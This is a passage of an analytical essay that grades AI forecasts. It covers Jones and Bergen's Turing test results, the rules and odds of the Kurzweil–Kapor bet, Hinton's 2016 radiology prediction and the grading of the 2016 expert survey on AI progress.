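*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which each judge chatted with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person, how confident they were and why. This is the three-party layout from Turing's paper, whereas many earlier tests had the judge talk to one witness at a time. Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games.

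The witnesses included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and Llama two sets of instructions. In one, they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the other, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

The replication included another 205 people, extended the conversations to 15 minutes, and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human. In the remaining cases they identified the machine correctly, since there were only two witnesses to choose between.

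| System | Minutes | Judges picked it as the human | Judges identified it correctly | At most 70% correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| Llama with persona | 5 | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| Llama without persona | 5 | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 21% | 79% | No |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
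| Llama with persona | 15 | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 83% | No |

Press coverage rightly focused on the persona, because GPT-4.5 succeeded half as often without it. But GPT-4.5 and Llama met the threshold in Turing's forecast even without the persona. They needed it only to meet Jones and Bergen's stricter standard, which required judges to pick the model at least as often as the real person.

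By that standard, Llama with the persona passed, because its 56% was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual human. Strictly speaking, the judges could tell GPT-4.5 and the humans apart, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

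The results very probably also meet Turing's comparison, which was with how often a man pretending to be a woman fools the interrogator. Jones and Bergen didn't run that game, so the exact target is unknown. But GPT-4.5 would fall short only if men fooled interrogators in more than 73% of games, and an interrogator who guessed at random would be wrong only half the time.

Using a persona is fair under Turing's forecast, because he predicted that people would be able to *programme* a computer to play well, and writing instructions for a language model is a way of programming it. The persona matters more to someone who wants to know what a model can do by itself. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out what that requires.

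ELIZA's score also shows how low Turing's threshold is, since a program from the 1960s came within seven points of it. Some judges in 2025 may have taken ELIZA for a human because it sounds nothing like a modern chatbot, so it might have done worse in 2000. Even so, the result is some evidence that a good scripted program could have reached 30% around Turing's deadline.

How late Turing was depends on which event a grader accepts:

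| Event | Year | Years after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman fools 33% of judges | 2014 | 14 |
| GPT-4 passes for human in 54% of conversations, in an earlier Jones and Bergen test with one witness at a time | 2024 | 24 |
| GPT-4.5 and Llama meet the threshold in the three-party game | 2025 | 25 |

The 2025 event fits the forecast best because it used Turing's setup and enough games to rule out luck. On that basis, Turing predicted 50 years for a milestone that took 75. Graders in 2000 and today should both mark the date wrong, but a grader in 2000 could not have known whether the predicted date was 25 years too early or 200.

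The 1952 estimate now looks wrong in the opposite direction. Jones and Bergen let judges ask whatever they liked, and the judges picked the best model as the human in nearly three-quarters of the games. If Newman's phrase "any chance" sets the threshold, a machine met it at least 27 years before Turing thought one could. Someone could object that Turing was imagining a longer and tougher examination and that 15 minutes with an untrained judge doesn't count, in which case the estimate would still be open.

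There are good reasons to want a tougher test. Most of the judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, and they tended to trust witnesses who made typing mistakes or didn't know things. The students did slightly better than the people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about the campus, which suggests that judges with better questions would catch more machines. Jones and Bergen did not test whether AI experts would do better. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a forum discussion of the results, one commenter objected to saying that AI had passed until it did so under different conditions.

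Bergen now thinks that the test measures "humanlikeness" more than intelligence. This is a reasonable change of mind about what a pass means, much like George Johnson's about Go. It doesn't affect the grade, because Turing's forecast was about how often the interrogator would be right. For the same reason, the forecast can have come true even if language models don't really think.

### The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

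The best-known attempt to set tougher conditions is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who said that none would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which specify most of what Turing left open.

A three-person committee runs the test. Its members are Kurzweil or his designee, Kapor or his designee, and a third person whom those two choose. If they can't agree, the Foundation appoints someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee writes the detailed procedures, picks the judges and decides how to settle its own deadlocks.

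Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Foundation may call a test session, and whoever calls it selects or provides one computer. If Kurzweil or another committee member calls a session before the last one, they must also find the money for it. The Foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before "the final one (in 2029)".

The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, the people whom the computer has to match. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. The computer can be any non-biological system, and it may emulate biological neurons but not contain them. The judges and foils must not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines, "whether used externally" or internally. Read literally, this rule could exclude anyone who uses a chatbot to help them think, which would make judges and foils hard to find by 2029. The committee will probably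 only ban such help during the test.

**The interviews.** Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each:

3 judges × 4 candidates × 2 hours = 24 hours of interviews

A session of the Kurzweil–Kapor test has at least three trials, each with 24 hours of interviews, for a total of at least 72 hours. Each interview lasts two hours. Jones and Bergen's judges divided five minutes between two witnesses, or about two and a half minutes each, so the Kurzweil–Kapor interviews are about 48 times as long. Both the computer and the human foils must try to seem human, and both may invent a life story.

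To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At the end, each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

**The deadline.** Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

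The ranking makes the test considerably harder. Suppose that the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 3 think Foil C is the machine, so the computer has fooled two judges and meets the first condition. But its median rank is higher than only one foil's, so it fails the test.

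In fact, a computer that nobody could tell from a person would often fail. Suppose that the judges have no idea which candidate is the computer, rank all four at random and call the lowest one the machine. Each judge can put the computer in any of four places, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. The computer's fate depends on its median rank:

- In 10 of the 64 cases its median is 1. At least two judges have caught it, and it fails.
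- In 32 cases its median is 3 or 4, and it always passes. For two foils to beat a median of 3, both would need a median of 4, which takes four top rankings, and three judges give only three.
- In the other 22 cases its median is 2, and it passes only if at least two foils have a median of 2 or lower. This adds the equivalent of 4 cases.

(32 + 4) ÷ 64 ≈ 56%

So a perfect imitation of a person would pass a single trial only 56% of the time. The rules also leave out something important, which is how many of the trials in a session the computer has to pass. With three trials per session, the committee's choice would have a large effect on the chances of this perfect imitator:

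| The computer must pass | Chance in one session | Chance of passing at least one of three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any one trial | 92% | Over 99% |
| At least two trials | 59% | 93% |
| All three trials | 18% | 44% |

The calculation assumes that each trial is independent. A computer that seemed more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did in short conversations, would do better than calculated. The table also shows that earlier sessions help Kurzweil, because he needs only one pass before the deadline and loses only the money and effort of holding a session if it fails.

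### How Kapor could win by default

The last rule gives Kapor the win by default. He could therefore win even if a laboratory could easily build a system that would pass, because the bet requires a demonstration in front of this committee. Jones and Bergen's experiments don't count, and neither would a much longer test that someone else ran.

This could happen if nobody holds a test. Under the rules, the people involved "may" call sessions. The rules treat a final session in 2029 as certain, but they don't make anyone responsible for arranging it and finding a computer.

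If nobody else calls a session, Kurzweil can call one himself. He has every reason to do so, and if he is unavailable, the Foundation must try to fill his seat with someone who represents his views. The caller normally has to pay for a session, but the rules waive this for the final one. Kurzweil and Kapor can also agree to change the rules if they turn out to be unfair, impossible to carry out or inconsistent with Turing's intent, and it would be hard to argue that Turing intended a computer to fail because nobody arranged a session. If only one of the two men is available, the committee can make the change instead.

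Kapor could also win if nobody builds a suitable system. Companies generally train their chatbots to be useful and to say that they are AI, so even a model with all of a person's knowledge might be identified as a machine in the first minute. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge University AI centre, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. A laboratory would gain little from spending months training a model to pass as human for two hours.

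But it might not take months. A persona prompt alone raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, and anyone with access to a model can write one. When Jones and Bergen tripled the length of the conversation, questioners got better at detecting the weaker program, ELIZA, whose score fell from 23% to 17%, but Llama's score stayed at 56%.

That is encouraging for Kurzweil, but two hours is eight times as long as 15 minutes, and each judge will spend all of it with one candidate. The judge can return to an earlier answer an hour later, or teach the candidate a game and see how it learns. A model also has to avoid typing too quickly and showing too much knowledge. Someone will probably need to do substantial engineering to prepare a system for this, even if the underlying model is capable enough. A default win therefore seems more likely to come from the lack of a suitable system than from the lack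 of a test.

If Kapor wins by default, Kurzweil's loss would still count, because he accepted rules that required a pass by the end of 2029. But it would be poor evidence that AI lacked the ability, and a grader who wanted to assess the ability would have to look at other tests. Likewise, a Kurzweil win would be poor evidence that AI had the ability if the committee accepted one lucky trial out of nine.

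### What forecasters thought of the bet

Two forecasting sites have asked the public who will win the bet. Metaculus users submit probabilities, and on 30 October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 people on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) was 85% for a pass. Manifold users instead trade shares with play money, and the price serves as the probability. On 13 July 2025, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%.

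Both figures are more than a year old and predate the publication of the 15-minute replication, so neither indicates the odds today. They are still worth comparing because a 25-point gap is large for two questions about the same event.

Part of the gap may come from the 15 weeks between the two dates. Another likely cause is how much weight people gave to the procedure. Manifold's page warns that only an announcement by the Long Now Foundation will settle the question, and that no other Turing test will play any role. Traders who read this have a reason to think about default wins and awkward rules, while someone who glances at the title of the Metaculus question might think mainly about how good AI will be. Suppose that both groups gave a 90% chance that a capable model would exist in time. Their forecasts would then imply very different chances that such a model would go on to win the bet:

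Metaculus: 85% ÷ 90% ≈ 94%  
Manifold: 60% ÷ 90% ≈ 67%

So the two groups could agree completely about AI and disagree only about the committee, the test and the deadline. (The 90% is an assumption, and neither site asked for it.)

How the sites combine opinions could also matter. On Manifold, a trader who believed Metaculus's 85% could buy at 60 and expect to get back 85 on average, but might have to wait until the end of 2029, for a return of about 8% a year. A trader who expected to do better on other questions would leave the price alone, even if they were sure it was too low. Manifold also describes its question as a duplicate of another, so some people with an opinion may have traded there instead. Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, but they also lose none if they stop updating an old forecast.

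It is hard to say which figure was better. Kurzweil can have several attempts, and the models had already done very well in short tests, which supports 85%. But somebody still has to build a perfect imitator, and even that could fail under some versions of the rules, which supports 60%. The Metaculus figure looks rather high unless the forecasters expected Kurzweil to use his earlier sessions.

A second Metaculus question gives another reason to doubt the 85%. In October 2025, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had 175 forecasters and a median date of 10 May 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. That puts the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 only a little above 50%, even though the question accepts tests other than Kurzweil's.

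A difference in the judges could justify some of this gap. "Informed" and "adversarial" imply judges who know how AI systems fail and try hard to expose them, whereas the bet lets its committee choose the judges. Judges with no special knowledge would make Kurzweil's task easier. But Kapor or his designee sits on the committee and will presumably ask for judges who are hard to fool. If he gets them, the two tests will be much the same, and it would make little sense to give one an 85% chance and the other not much more than 50%.

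## Radiology: a forecast about skill graded by jobs

Turing's forecast and Kurzweil's bet both described a test that a machine would have to pass. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, but he didn't describe a test. People often cite his forecast as one of the worst in AI, usually because hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, but the number of radiologists is weak evidence of whether AI does better than they do.

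### What Hinton said

Hinton was speaking on 27 October 2016 at a conference that the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held in Toronto. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody else on stage objected. The remarks contain three separate statements:

- Advice: "People should stop training radiologists now."
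- A forecast about skill: it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning "is going to do better than radiologists".
- A date: "within five years", followed by "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

A trainee doctor's article in The New Republic quotes that last sentence in full, but other accounts cut it. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, replaces the mention of ten years with an ellipsis. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, ends the quotation before the ten-year hedge and gives the predicted arrival as 2021. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took the hedge into account and proposed November 2026 as the test date.

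A strict grader can close the window in October 2021, because Hinton called the five-year date obvious, while a generous one can wait until October 2026. The ten-year hedge also seems to defend his advice, since he was saying that existing radiologists could cover the gap if AI took that long. It seems fair to grade the forecast at both dates but give less credit for success in year ten than in year five.

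Hinton also didn't say whether "do better than radiologists" meant on one kind of scan or on all of them, or whether it meant better than the average radiologist or the best.

### Skill at finding one disease

The forecast is easiest to defend for narrow tasks. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology models are built to detect a single finding in a single type of image. A radiologist would need to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

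Researchers have studied breast screening especially closely. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists when it read mammograms on its own. A grader in 2021 could have used that comparison, published in 2019, to mark the forecast right for mammography. However, the comparison relied on reader studies, in which radiologists work through a prepared set of cases. According to the same recommendations, AI was only about as good as humans when researchers compared it with the original readings from routine screening, so a verdict of "right" in 2021 was defensible but generous.

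Later evidence from routine screening is more favorable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up to identify missed cancers. Working alone, the AI caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human. The difference, about nine extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, was within the margin the researchers allowed. They also ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the new data differed enough from the old to require a different threshold for raising an alarm.

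A randomized trial gives the best evidence on patients, but it tested a slightly different claim. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read it and helped them spot cancers.

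| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the result shows that screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, within the trial's 20% margin. Earlier results from the same trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes, showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. Since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial compares radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't. A grader can't use it to judge whether AI alone does better than a radiologist.

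A grader at the close of the strict five-year window in October 2021 also could not have known how well the AI then in use was working. The trial had begun enrolling women that April, but the results above did not appear until January 2026 because the researchers had to wait to see which women developed cancer after a clear screening.

### Skill at reading the whole scan

A radiologist reading an abdominal scan has to notice anything that might be wrong in any organ. Almost ten years after Hinton's talk, Gans wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for. That assessment now looks too pessimistic, at least for one kind of scan.

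*RADAR* describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them. It covers 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures. *Science* published the work on 18 September 2026, less than six weeks before Hinton's ten-year window closed. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) describes a test in which the model and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions each read scans from 300 patients. The model's average performance was better than that of all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than the model.

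This is the strongest evidence for Hinton's forecast on a broad reading, but it covers only contrast-enhanced CT of the abdomen. Radiologists in a hospital can also consult the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, so they would probably perform better there than they did in the test.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can attempt almost any type of image, but they have done worse. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Google's newest model scored 51%.

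The lab's second version has 200 cases and lets the model or radiologist say "I don't know" without losing points. A confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer earns. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The leading model was nearly level with the radiologists on the percentage of correct diagnoses, so their clear win depends on penalizing confident mistakes. Both tests use deliberately hard cases, so neither shows how the models would do on ordinary scans.

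By October 2026, AI was better than most radiologists at some important tasks, including one that covers many diseases, but nobody had shown that it was better at reading medical images in general.

### What happened to the jobs

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, summarizes Hinton's forecast as "Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years", followed by the advice. But under its grading rule, the forecast succeeds only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, with falling demand or headcount. The scorecard marks the forecast "Missed" because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

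The forecast was about what AI would be able to do, but the grader judged it by whether AI was deployed, and measured deployment by its expected effect on jobs. The headcount figures are good evidence that AI did not displace radiologists, but they would look the same whether AI read scans well or badly.

Other employment figures support the same conclusion. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years and that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened". Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. Gans quotes Mousa's figures for 2025, when US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places and vacancy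 rates were at an all-time high.

Some graders use evidence even further removed from the original claim. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) sets the forecast beside a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, while Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results, so the shortage is not evidence for or against his forecast.

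Demand for scans explains how AI can improve while the number of radiologists grows. In the tests of the abdominal CT model, AI assistance cut the average reading time by 30.7%. If every radiologist saved that much time:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.307) ≈ 1.44

The same number of radiologists could read 44% more scans, so hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 44%. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) says the number of radiologists has not kept up with the growing use of CT. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Mousa's article, and much of the rest on supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors.

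### Grading the advice

Hinton is partly to blame for people judging his forecast by the number of working radiologists. His advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if better AI means that hospitals will need fewer of them, and his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff sounds like a warning that they will lose their jobs. A listener could reasonably conclude that he was predicting unemployment, even though he gave a date only for AI doing better than radiologists.

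Gans separates the prediction from the prescription, and argues that only the prediction was within Hinton's expertise. The advice can't be true or false, but a grader can ask what would have happened if people had followed it. A radiology residency in the United States takes about five years. If programmes had stopped admitting trainees after Hinton's talk, the first missing class would have been the one due to finish in 2022. The advice therefore could not have reduced the number of qualified radiologists by October 2021, even if every hospital had obeyed it. By October 2026, five classes would have been missing. At a rough 1,000 people per class:

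5 × 1,000 = 5,000 radiologists, or about 14% of the 2023 total

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad on the evidence of the first ten years, because losing new radiologists during a shortage would have been harmful. His claim that there were "plenty of radiologists already" also looks wrong now. A career lasts for decades, so AI may yet take over much of the work of people who entered training in 2016, but hospitals needed them in the meantime. The trainee who wrote in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

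### Hinton's own account

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The clarification fits the words "do better" quite well, but the five-year date was still wrong, because AI was not better at image analysis in general by 2021.

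Hinton was more critical of himself a year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist because he didn't particularly like people, and who only interpreted scans. Hinton now expects radiologists to keep doing other things, such as discussing treatment with patients. But he still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases".

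In the same interview, Hinton said he had predicted in 2016 that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This is a much stronger claim than the one he made on stage, because hospitals could keep asking radiologists to read scans for years after AI became better at it. Like his critics, Hinton replaced a forecast about skill with one about jobs, and so conceded more than his original words require.

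Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports Hinton's estimate that he was off by about a factor of three, which would extend his five years to fifteen and move the date to 2031. A grader should treat that as a new forecast, because extending the original window after it has closed would unfairly favour Hinton.

### Which verdicts survive

The verdict depends on which claim the grader chooses, and for some claims on the date as well:

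| What the grader takes Hinton to have said | October 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will beat most radiologists at some kinds of scan | Arguably right, on reader studies of mammograms | Right |
| AI will beat radiologists at reading images in general | Wrong | Still wrong, but much closer |
| Radiologists will stop reading scans | Wrong | Wrong |
| There will be fewer radiologists | Wrong | Wrong |
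| People should stop training radiologists | Too soon to see the effect | Bad advice |

The extra five years help Hinton on the claims about skill but not on the claims about who reads the scans or how many people have jobs, because a capability takes time to change a profession. Gans repeats two of Mousa's explanations for the delay: developers need new approval when they retrain a model, and insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once.

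"Deployed" is ambiguous here too. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that already help radiologists detect abnormalities, measure tumors and decide which scans are urgent. AI had therefore been deployed in radiology by 2026 if the word means ordinary use as an aid, but not if it means that hospitals let AI read most scans without a radiologist. A forecaster who expected the latter within ten years was wrong, even if laboratories achieved everything Hinton predicted.

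## The 2016 expert survey: one set of forecasts, several grades

Hinton made a single forecast and named no test for it. A few months earlier, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues had asked machine learning researchers for dated, numerical forecasts about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Two people graded the answers in 2023, and both were impressed. Their verdicts partly reflect when they graded, which answers they used and what they accepted as proof. Some of the forecasts look much worse in late 2026.

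### What the researchers forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is based on a survey of people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 responded in May and June 2016. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so between 24 and 52 people considered each one.

Some respondents got the fixed-probability form, with chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The others got the fixed-year form, whose shortest window was ten years. As in the group's later survey, "feasible" meant that a top laboratory could do the task within a year, whether or not it would choose to.

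Both graders used the fixed-probability answers, since none of the fixed-year windows had closed by 2023. This left them with small samples. Only 24 people considered the computer game StarCraft, so if Grace and her colleagues handed out the two forms evenly, its median date comes from about a dozen people's answers.

The published paper combines the two forms, which gives different dates for some tasks:

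| Task | Median, fixed-probability form | Median, both forms combined |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 7 years | 9.6 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 35 years | 33.8 years |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 years | 43.4 years |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 years | 6 years |
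| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 5.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 4 years | 3 years |

If AI could write the essay in early 2023, the experts' fixed-probability answers were exactly right, while the forecast reported in the paper was about three years too late.

### Ten tasks met, about nine expected

Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the forecasts as of February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a laboratory might need a year to build something that is already feasible, he compared the experts' forecasts for five and a half years with what laboratories had publicly done after six and a half. He judged that AI had accomplished 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

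He also calculated a Brier score, for which he needed a single probability for each task. He rounded down to the nearest probability in the question. For example, the experts gave the school essay a 10% chance after two years and a 50% chance after seven. Five and a half years falls between the two, so the forecast counted as 10%, although a straight line between the points would give 38%. Four tasks that had not yet reached 10% also count as 10% here:

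| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Met | Not met | Total of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

6.80 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21

This is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Levermore then tested whether the experts would have scored better if they had expected faster or slower progress overall. He found that they would have scored 0.27 (his summary gives 0.26) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to arrive 1.5 times sooner. Applying his rounding rule to his published table gives smaller gaps, with scores of about 0.24 and 0.25, but the experts' actual dates still score best.

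A score of 0.21 is still modest. Someone who knew that AI would meet ten tasks, but not which ten, could have scored the same by giving every task a 31% chance. The experts did know something about the order, though. When Levermore randomly swapped their dates between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He tried only one random arrangement, and the average over all of them is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage was real but smaller than his comparison suggests.

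The experts also look better in the comparison of ten tasks met with nine expected than in Levermore's score. He reached nine by interpolating each forecast between the experts' three dates. The score uses rounded-down probabilities that add up to only about seven, which makes the experts look too pessimistic.

### Four disputed verdicts

Levermore's first version gave the experts a score of 0.19. He changed two verdicts after objections from the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who was working on his own grading.

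The StarCraft task was to beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. Levermore first counted this as met because of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that by 2019 could beat 99.8% of players. He changed his verdict to "not met" because AlphaStar had not shown that it could beat the very best players on equal terms, and it didn't work from the raw screen. If the task only had to be feasible, one could reasonably defend the original verdict by arguing that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and that a laboratory could have removed the limit and added software to read the screen.

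Levermore changed his verdict in the other direction for the task of explaining a game-playing program's moves. He played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well, and decided the task was met.

He kept his verdict that AI could not yet write the school essay. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a forum copy of his analysis, he described giving ChatGPT the survey's own example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Alexander thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came out that February, was good enough. Levermore agreed that counting it would be reasonable and worked out the effect:

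| StarCraft | Game explanation | School essay | Tasks met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | Not met | 10 | 0.19 |
| Not met | Met | Not met | 10 | 0.21 |
| Not met | Met | Met | 11 | 0.24 |

The StarCraft verdict made no difference to the score, because a 50% forecast costs 0.25 whatever happens. Each of the other two tasks had a rounded forecast of 10%, so changing the verdict from "not met" to "met" moves the score by:

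(0.81 − 0.01) ÷ 32 = 0.025

Two such changes worsen the experts' score from fairly good to barely better than answering 50% throughout. But the rounding exaggerates the effect. With a forecast of 38% for the essay, the same change of verdict would have moved the score by less than 0.01.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts questioned another milestone marked as met, writing Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The survey described a system "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models had seen plenty of quicksort code in training, so he thought they didn't qualify. Levermore took "given only" to refer to what the system receives with the request. That reading seems more natural to users of such tools than to the researchers of 2016, who were thinking of systems that learn an algorithm from examples.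 Marking the task as not met would bring the score back to 0.19.

### Why Alexander's verdict was "just right"

In June 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, looked for the year AI first achieved each task and compared it with the experts' median. Overall, he found it hard to reach any verdict other than "just right". His list of achieved tasks adds only the essay to Levermore's, and he dated it to 2023, the year the experts had expected.

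Alexander reported that the experts had been too optimistic about six tasks and too pessimistic about six. His table shows six tasks that arrived early, but by strict dates it shows eight that were late. Three of those arrived between six months and a year after the median forecast, and the other five had still not arrived.

Early-grading bias also partly explains the balance. Fifteen tasks had a median date of 2026, including all six that arrived early. In June 2023 these tasks could count as early but not yet as late, so the tally excluded the other nine. Among the nine tasks with median dates up to 2022, only poker arrived on time.

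Alexander was also impressed that only one task, Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the experts' 10% and 90% dates. But only three tasks had reached their 90% date by then, so few forecasts could have missed the range by being too early.

His verdicts vary even within the article. In the table for the 2016 survey, he marks two tasks as achieved, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from a video, but in the table for a later survey he marks both as not achieved. By the stricter verdicts, the 2016 experts were too pessimistic about four tasks, and "just right" is harder to defend.

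### Angry Birds: feasible but not demonstrated?

In Angry Birds, the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players at new levels within four years, and a 90% chance within six. No program had done this by 2023, although the game's simple controls and clear score made it seem an ideal problem for AI.

Levermore thought the main reason was that no leading laboratory had seriously tried. If so, the experts may have been right, because they were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do the task. Levermore counted only public achievements, and acknowledged that this was stricter than the question. He also made a rough guess about four unmet tasks: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and beating Go champions with no more practice than a human gets. He thought top laboratories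 would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of them if they had started a year earlier.

The survey's wording keeps an optimistic forecast from being proved wrong, because nobody can show that an attempt no laboratory made would have failed. A grader who requires a demonstration can grade the Angry Birds forecast, but is then grading a slightly different forecast from the one the experts made.

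The date of grading matters here too. Levermore checked the forecasts at five and a half years, when Angry Birds still counted as 50%. Six months later it would have counted as 90%:

| Forecast checked at | Probability used | Squared gap if met | Squared gap if not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 years | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The task that Alexander singled out as the experts' one confident mistake therefore did them no special harm in Levermore's score.

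### The same questions in 2022

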